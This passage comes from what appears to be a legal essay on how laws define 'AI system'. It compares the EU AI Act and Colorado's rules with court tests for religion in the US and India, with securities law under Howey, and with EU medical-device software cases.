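| California | No person understands the output, reviews it with other relevant information and has authority to change the decision | Outside, if she really does all three |
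| Colorado | The output is more than a minimal factor and affects the outcome | Inside |

Colorado's test is the hardest to avoid, because the employer would have to argue that a ranking it paid for made almost no difference. But the test's scope is still disputed. The state's draft rules would presume material influence in some situations. Crenshaw (2026), writing for the U.S. Chamber of Commerce in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, asks for a narrower presumption, while the privacy group EPIC and two other organisations want stronger rules.

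This is still a better argument than the one over logistic regression, because whether an applicant needs an explanation depends directly on whether the score influenced the decision, and often not on how its weights were set. An authority can also look for evidence of influence, for example by checking how often recruiters interview someone from the bottom half of the ranking.

### What a law loses without the category

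A register needs a category of things to register. The AI Act will require providers to list most high-risk systems in a public EU database, where researchers and journalists can find them before anyone complains. A ban on discrimination does not create such a list. Registering charities in England also requires a category, because officials must know which organisations can apply, and a general criminal law like Oregon's ban on peyote would not specify that.

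Rules that only prohibit harm also usually apply after the harm is done. A rejected applicant must suspect discrimination, find a lawyer and prove the case, perhaps after the same tool has rejected thousands of others. Testing and documentation before release can prevent some of that harm. Colorado's new law gives up much of this protection. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026) explains that the state replaced its regulation of "high-risk" systems with a framework of transparency, documentation and consumer rights. Someone who loses a job or loan gets an explanation and a chance to correct wrong data.

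Colorado could have changed terms and still required companies to assess their automated decision systems in advance, as the Algorithmic Accountability Act would have done. A register could also list every program that ranks job applicants, whatever its design. For harms that come from decisions about people, a category based on the decision can support nearly every rule that a category of AI can.

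Writing the law without a definition of AI works much less well for model developers. A company that trains a large general-purpose model does not decide who gets a loan, and it may not know who will use the model or for what. If the model could help someone make a biological weapon, a legislature will want tests and security measures before the release, even though murder is already illegal and victims' families might sue the developer afterwards. The legislature then has to say which developers must carry them out. A rule for everyone who writes software would be far too broad, and even one limited to software that could help a murderer would include the makers of map apps. California and the EU therefore use compute thresholds and descriptions of what a model can do. These define a kind of AI, even if the statute never needs to define AI as a whole.

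## Differences that limit the comparison

A regulator who applies a compute threshold can ask a developer for its training records and check the calculation. American officials face much tighter limits when they decide whether something is religious, which explains some of their trouble. Religion and AI also differ in who suffers from a wrong decision, and in how people adapt to a test. On some of these points, the laws on investments and medical software are better guides than religion law.

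### What American officials may not ask

Wisconsin makes most employers contribute to an unemployment fund. It exempts churches, and it exempts non-profit organisations that a church controls only if they are "operated primarily for religious purposes". Congress passed a similar exemption in 1970, and more than forty states have one.

The Catholic Charities Bureau is the social ministry of the Catholic diocese of Superior, in northern Wisconsin, and the bishop is its president. Its affiliates mainly help people with disabilities find work and manage daily life. They hire and serve people of any faith or none, and they do not teach Catholicism to their clients. In 1972 the Bureau told the state that its work was charitable, educational and rehabilitative, without calling it religious, and it had paid into the state's unemployment insurance system ever since. In 2016, after a state court had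 exempted one of its affiliates from that system, the Bureau and four other affiliates applied for the same exemption. The state labour department refused. An administrative judge reversed that refusal, a review commission reversed the judge, a trial court reversed the commission, and an appeals court reversed the trial court.

In *Catholic Charities Bureau, Inc. v. State of Wisconsin Labor and Industry Review* (2024), the Wisconsin Supreme Court upheld the refusal to exempt the Bureau by four votes to three. Justice Ann Walsh Bradley wrote that officials must examine both an organisation's motives and its activities. She accepted that the Bureau's motives were religious, but thought a test of motives alone would let organisations exempt themselves by claiming a religious purpose. The Archbishop of Milwaukee had testified that he oversaw ten hospitals and five colleges, and their thousands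 of employees might then lose state cover.

Bradley judged the activities against a list of typical religious ones from a 1981 tax case, including worship, outreach, ceremonies and religious education. The affiliates' work was nothing like these. One affiliate had operated for years with no religious connection before it joined the diocese in 2014, and its services did not change when it joined.

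All nine U.S. Supreme Court justices disagreed with the Wisconsin Supreme Court in *Catholic Charities Bureau, Inc. v. Wisconsin Labor and Industry Review Commission* (2025). Justice Sonia Sotomayor pointed out that the Bureau's affiliates could have received the exemption from unemployment taxes for the same work if they had tried to convert their clients or had helped only Catholics. The Bureau said Catholic teaching forbids both, while some Protestant denominations seem to take a different view. Wisconsin's test therefore depended on a theological choice. Sotomayor compared it to an exemption only for religions that perform baptisms or hold services on Sunday.

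A state that prefers some religions to others needs a compelling reason and a rule that closely fits it. Wisconsin said it wanted to protect workers, but its rule was under-inclusive for that purpose because it exempted the same kind of charity when a church ran it directly. The Bureau's own scheme also paid largely equivalent benefits. The state's second purpose was to avoid ruling on doctrine when a religious employer dismissed someone for misconduct, but the exemption was over-inclusive because, as Sotomayor wrote, it covered "both the janitor and the priest". Under such strict review, either fault can be enough to invalidate a rule.

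The ruling left open how Wisconsin should end the discrimination. Christopher Lund, a law professor quoted by the Wisconsin Law Journal (2025), described the choice as whether to "level up or level down". *Remedial Response Brief of the State Parties* (Kaul, Roth and Gibson, 2025) argued for levelling down by abolishing the exemption for church-controlled charities. Churches and ministers would have stayed exempt, and the charities could have reimbursed the state for any benefits paid to former staff instead of paying the tax. The Wisconsin Supreme Court's order of December 2025 instead declared the Bureau and its four affiliates eligible for the exemption. The order did not explain how officials should recognise an organisation "operated primarily for religious purposes".

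Courts may find it hard to devise a test. Bradley had said that none of the activities on her list was required, but her approach still failed. Her list looks much like the factor tests that other American courts and the IRS use. The IRS's fourteen criteria for a church, for example, include regular services and Sunday schools. The IRS could reply that its criteria concern how a body is organised, and that refusing a body the privileges of a church does not deny that anyone has a religion. Still, any factor that some faiths reject on principle now looks vulnerable. Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson, who agreed with the result, wrote separately that Congress had meant the federal exemption to depend on what an organisation does, according to SCOTUSblog. Even on that reading, judges would have to decide which of its activities are religious.

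Officials who examine a bank's software can read the code, run the program, call experts and conclude that the bank has misunderstood its own model. They can do this because the choice between a decision tree and a regression, unlike religious belief, is not a matter of conscience.

Companies in the European Union have a right to equal treatment, but courts apply it less strictly. In 2008 the steelmaker Arcelor complained that the EU's emissions trading scheme covered steel but left out chemicals and aluminium, which also release carbon dioxide. The Court of Justice accepted that the industries were comparable but let the legislature start with steel, partly because the chemical industry had so many plants that including them would have made the new scheme hard to run. Courts would probably be just as lenient with the legislature if a lender complained that the AI Act covered its decision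 tree but not a rival's regression. Legislators can therefore keep a rough boundary for AI, whereas American courts would strike down a boundary that rough between one church and another.

### Courts that do judge doctrine

Some courts outside the United States routinely rule on religious doctrine. *Sabarimala Reference* (Bakshi, 2026) recounts that India's Supreme Court distinguished religious practices from secular ones in 1954, and in 1961 limited protection to practices that are "essential and integral" to a religion. Indian judges have since had to decide what is essential to a religion. In 1994, they held that a mosque was not essential to Islam because Muslims can pray anywhere.

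The test itself is now under review. The temple at Sabarimala, in Kerala, used to bar women between the ages of 10 and 50. In 2018 the Supreme Court ruled against the custom by four votes to one, holding among other things that it was not an essential religious practice. After receiving more than fifty petitions to reconsider, the Court referred the wider questions about religious freedom to a larger bench in 2019. Nine judges heard sixteen days of argument in April and May 2026. They had not ruled by late November, but Bar & Bench's *Supreme Court likely to pronounce verdict in Sabarimala reference case by December* reports that one of them, Justice B. V. Nagarathna, hinted that a judgment might come by 18 December.

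The Supreme Court Observer's *Sabarimala Reference* describes how lawyers on both sides attacked the essential-practices test. The government's lawyer, Tushar Mehta, wanted judges to ask only whether a practice is religious and then whether it violates public order, health, morality or other fundamental rights. Another advocate, A. M. Singhvi, would have let judges check whether a belief is genuine but not whether it is essential, which is close to the American sincerity test. M. R. Shamshad doubted that any replacement would keep judges out of theology. Even judges who only measured how badly a law harms a religion would have to study its teaching.

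Justice Nagarathna suggested that a court need only identify secular practices and could treat everything else as religious. Justice Ahsanuddin Amanullah replied that the court would still need a standard for telling the two apart. The European Commission has the same difficulty with the definition of an AI system, because describing the kinds of software it excludes is not much easier than describing the kinds it includes.

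India's experience suggests that neutrality explains only part of the difficulty of defining religion. Its judges have been free to examine doctrine for seventy years, yet in April 2026 one of them still asked counsel how to test whether a practice is religious and "against what standard", the Supreme Court Observer reported. AI regulators have an advantage over these judges because engineers with the same files can usually agree on what a program does, though they may disagree on whether it "infers".

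### Who pays for a mistake

If a court wrongly finds that a belief is not religious, the believer may have to choose between her conscience and her job. The opposite error usually places a small burden on each taxpayer or requires an employer to rearrange a rota. The trial judge in *Meyers* therefore had good reason to resolve doubts in favour of religion, as he said he would.

If the AI Act wrongly covers a program, its maker must do the paperwork and testing, and customers may lose a useful product if the maker abandons it. Wrongly excluding a program can harm people who never chose to use it.

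A little algebra shows how these costs should affect a doubtful case. Let *p* be the probability that a program is of the kind the law means to regulate, *H* the harm from wrongly leaving it out, and *C* the cost of wrongly including it. Leaving it out has an expected cost of *pH*, and including it has an expected cost of (1 − *p*)*C*. Including it is better when *pH* exceeds (1 − *p*)*C*, which means when:

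*p* > *C* / (*C* + *H*)

If wrongly excluding a hiring tool does four times as much damage as wrongly including it, the regulator should include the tool whenever the chance that it belongs is above one in five. Wrongly excluding a program that forecasts ice-cream sales does almost no damage, so the regulator should be nearly certain that it belongs before including it. Nobody can measure the damage from either mistake precisely, but the formula shows why the right answer in doubtful cases depends on what the program is for.

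The same reasoning also favours counting a doubtful case as a religion when refusing an exemption would do serious harm. But this benefits the person claiming the exemption, whereas counting a doubtful system as AI burdens the company.

The contrast is weaker when a religious exemption takes something from other people, because religion law then faces much the same choice as AI law. Bradley read Wisconsin's exemption narrowly because the unemployment law exists to protect workers. The Bureau's staff had equivalent cover from another scheme, but an employer without such a scheme could wrongly win the same exemption and leave its workers without cover.

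### Fines and fair warning

Companies can reasonably object to having doubts resolved against them, because the AI Act imposes heavy fines. A company that engages in a prohibited practice can be fined up to €35 million or 7 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover. For breaches of most other duties, the limits are €15 million or 3 per cent. In each case the higher figure applies, except to small firms, which face the lower one. Once the high-risk rules apply, a bank with a turnover of €2 billion that wrongly treated its credit model as ordinary software could in principle be fined up to €60 million.

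European courts require fair warning before a penalty, but they do not expect perfect definitions. The Court of Justice held in *Könecke* (1984) that even a non-criminal penalty needs a clear and unambiguous legal basis. In *Cantoni v France* (1996), a supermarket manager had sold vitamin C and other products that French law reserved for pharmacies. He argued that the legal definition of a "medicinal product" was too vague to support a conviction. The European Court of Human Rights rejected this argument, accepting that general words leave grey areas and holding that a definition is good enough if it is clear in the large majority of cases. It also expected people in business to take legal advice about the risks of their trade.

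Article 3(1) would probably pass this test as a whole, since most software clearly falls inside or outside the definition. A fine over plain logistic regression would be harder to defend. The European Central Bank found "no clarity yet" on whether it is covered, and a lender could show that it had relied on the Commission's own guidelines. That may not be a complete defence. In *Schenker* (2013), a competition case, the Court of Justice held that companies could not escape a fine by relying on a lawyer's advice or a national authority's decision that had misjudged the law.

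The AI Act allows a compromise, because authorities setting a fine must consider whether the breach was intentional or negligent. An authority could hold that a borderline credit model is an AI system, order the bank to comply from then on, and fine it little or nothing for past noncompliance. This would protect applicants without punishing the bank for failing to predict a close decision.

Believers can face worse penalties than fines. Elliott Welsh received a three-year prison sentence before the Supreme Court decided that his ethics counted as religion. American courts have still tolerated a very vague definition, perhaps because the underlying duty was clear. Welsh knew the law required him to accept induction, and the Quaintances knew it banned marijuana. They were unsure only whether they qualified for an exception. A bank that misreads Article 3(1) may not know it has a duty at all,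 so vagueness is a more serious fault in a definition that imposes duties than in one that lifts them.

### Adapting to the test

People change their behaviour to suit a legal test, as the Indian spiritual order Ananda Marga did. The order was founded in 1955 and in 1966 began teaching its members the *tandava*, a dance they performed with a skull and a knife. Police in Calcutta restricted the dance in public processions. In 1983 the Supreme Court ruled against the order, noting that the dance was newer than the order and that no scripture required members to perform it in public. The order then added such a requirement to a revised edition of its book of conduct, and a lower court accepted this. The Supreme Court reversed that decision in 2004 by two votes to one. The majority reasoned that practices added later by a religion's leaders cannot be essential parts of it.

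The majority had a fair reason for suspicion, but its rule is too strict because religions change, and a living founder can sincerely add a duty. The Court's reasoning fixes the set of protected practices for an old faith and makes it nearly impossible for a young one to acquire any.

Adaptation is often difficult to prove. The Bureau in Wisconsin called its work charitable in 1972 and religious in 2016, and one affiliate joined the diocese without changing its services. These changes could have been tactical, but no court found that the affiliate had joined to avoid the tax, and Catholics considered charity a religious duty long before Wisconsin taxed payrolls.

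There is clearer evidence of engineers designing products to fall outside a rule. In October 2022 the United States restricted exports to China of advanced chips used for AI. The rule covered chips that exceeded a limit on computing performance and could also exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes a second or more. Nvidia's A100 chip exchanged data at exactly 600. About a month later Nvidia was offering Chinese customers the A800, a nearly identical chip that exchanged data at 400. It later made the H800, a similarly slowed version of a newer chip, and DeepSeek trained its V3 model on about two thousand of them. In October 2023 the US government dropped the limit on data exchange and tightened the limits on computing performance, which brought both chips under the export restrictions.

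Nvidia read a published limit and designed a product below it, which was not dishonest. The government had chosen to limit a feature that the company could reduce without losing much of what customers wanted. A definition of AI based on technique has the same weakness, as with Poretschkin and Naeven's two credit scorecards.

Some adaptation to a legal definition is welcome. If a law exists because nobody can explain a model's decisions, and a lender responds by switching to an explainable model, the law has worked even though it no longer covers the lender. Likewise, a religious group that starts holding weekly services to qualify as a church has become more like one. For each element of a definition, drafters could therefore ask what a company would have to change to escape it and whether they would welcome that change.

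### Old cases and new ones

AI seems to change much faster than religion, so a definition of AI might fail sooner. Officials have had to deal with new kinds of AI quickly. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and four months later Italy's data protection authority ordered the company to stop processing Italians' data. By December 2023, EU negotiators had agreed on a chapter for general-purpose AI models that was not in the Commission's 2021 proposal. Ethical Culture, by contrast, was eighty years old when its Washington society won a tax exemption, though Singularism was in court about a year after it opened.

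The God test failed because it did not fit established religions, not because new ones appeared. The most awkward case was Buddhism, which is older than Christianity. Lord Denning had based his definition on the religions he knew best, and the number of people in Britain who practised others had grown.

Most of the disputed cases under Article 3(1) also involve old technologies. Logistic regression, expert systems and chess programs existed decades before the Act, while hardly anyone doubts that the newest chatbots are AI systems. The speed of AI research therefore matters mainly for rules about how capable or dangerous a model is. Religion law offers little guidance on such rules, because courts do not normally have to assess whether a faith has become more powerful since the last case.

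### Orange groves and investment contracts

American securities law is a closer match in one respect, because there too a label brings duties that companies would like to avoid. Anyone who sells a "security" to the public must normally register it and disclose information about the business. The Securities Act of 1933 defines the word with a long list that includes stocks and bonds but also the vague term "investment contract".

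The Supreme Court explained that term in *SEC v. W. J. Howey Co.* (1946). The Howey company owned orange groves in Florida and sold narrow strips of them, many to guests at a nearby resort hotel. Most buyers lived far away and knew nothing about growing fruit, so they also signed a contract under which a sister company tended the trees, sold the oranges and sent them a share of the profit. Howey said it was selling land and services. The Court held that it was selling investment contracts, which it defined by four elements:

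- a person invests money;
- the money goes into a common enterprise;
- the person expects a profit;
- the profit comes from the efforts of others.

Justice Frank Murphy called this a flexible principle that could meet the "countless and variable schemes" of people who seek to use other people's money.

*Howey* has two advantages over the religion cases as a model for AI. Courts have long applied it to companies that deny they are selling securities, and they look at what a deal does rather than what the seller calls it. In 1975 the Supreme Court held that "stock" in a New York housing cooperative was not a security, because people bought it to get a flat to live in. In 2020 a federal judge stopped the messaging company Telegram from delivering a digital currency for which it had raised $1.7 billion from wealthy investors. Telegram said the coins would no longer be securities when it delivered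 them, but the judge treated the first sale and the expected resale to the public as one scheme.

The other advantage is that the four elements show why buyers need protection. Someone who depends on another person's efforts for a profit needs to know what that person is doing, and disclosure provides that information. The phrase "infers how to generate outputs" has no such clear link to the harm that the AI Act addresses. A definition closer to *Howey* might cover software when people rely on its output for an important decision and cannot readily check how that output was produced. Both credit scorecards would probably meet the first half of that definition, though lenders would dispute whether they meet the second.

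But *Howey* has not made outcomes predictable. In July 2023 a federal judge in New York held that the company Ripple had sold securities when it sold digital tokens directly to institutions, but not when it sold them to anonymous buyers on exchanges. Less than three weeks later, another judge of the same court rejected that distinction in a case about a different company. The Ripple case lasted from 2020 to 2025. *Howey* works partly because investors who lose money know what they bought and from whom, so they can sue more easily than a rejected job applicant.

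### Software as a medical device

European law on medical devices offers a closer comparison still, since it already classifies software. Philips sold a program that helped doctors in intensive care units prescribe drugs. It carried the CE mark, which shows that a product meets EU rules and lets its maker sell it throughout the Union. France then required software that assists with prescriptions to pass a national certification as well. Philips and Snitem, a trade association for medical technology, argued that France could not impose this requirement on a device that already had the mark. A French court asked the Court of Justice whether such software was a medical device, given that it never touches a patient.

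In *Snitem* (2017), the Court of Justice held that a program is a medical device if its maker intends it for a medical purpose and it uses a particular patient's data to detect, for example, a drug interaction or an excessive dose. A program that only stores or transmits records is not a medical device. If a product combines several modules, only those with a medical function need to meet the rules for devices.

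Philips wanted the label in this case, despite its duties, because it gave the company access to the whole European market. The AI Act might create the same incentive if national governments added their own requirements for software outside its definition.

*Snitem* also suggests a way to avoid the dispute over technique. A module that adds up doses by arithmetic and one that predicts reactions with a neural network are both devices if they serve the same medical purpose, because a wrong dose from either can kill. Dividing a product into modules might also help with large business systems, which may combine a hiring tool with a payroll calculator. It would help less with a credit scorecard, because neither the algorithm that chooses the bands nor the regression makes the decision alone.

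This model's main weakness is that it depends on what the maker intends. In *Brain Products* (2012), one company complained that a rival was selling equipment for recording brain signals without certifying it as a medical device. The rival said it did not intend the equipment for medical use, and the Court of Justice held that equipment without a medical purpose did not need certification, even though it measured the human body. That rule is sensible for a laboratory instrument, but a general-purpose chatbot is a harder case because its maker can truthfully say that it has no medical purpose while many thousands of people ask it what dose of a medicine to take.
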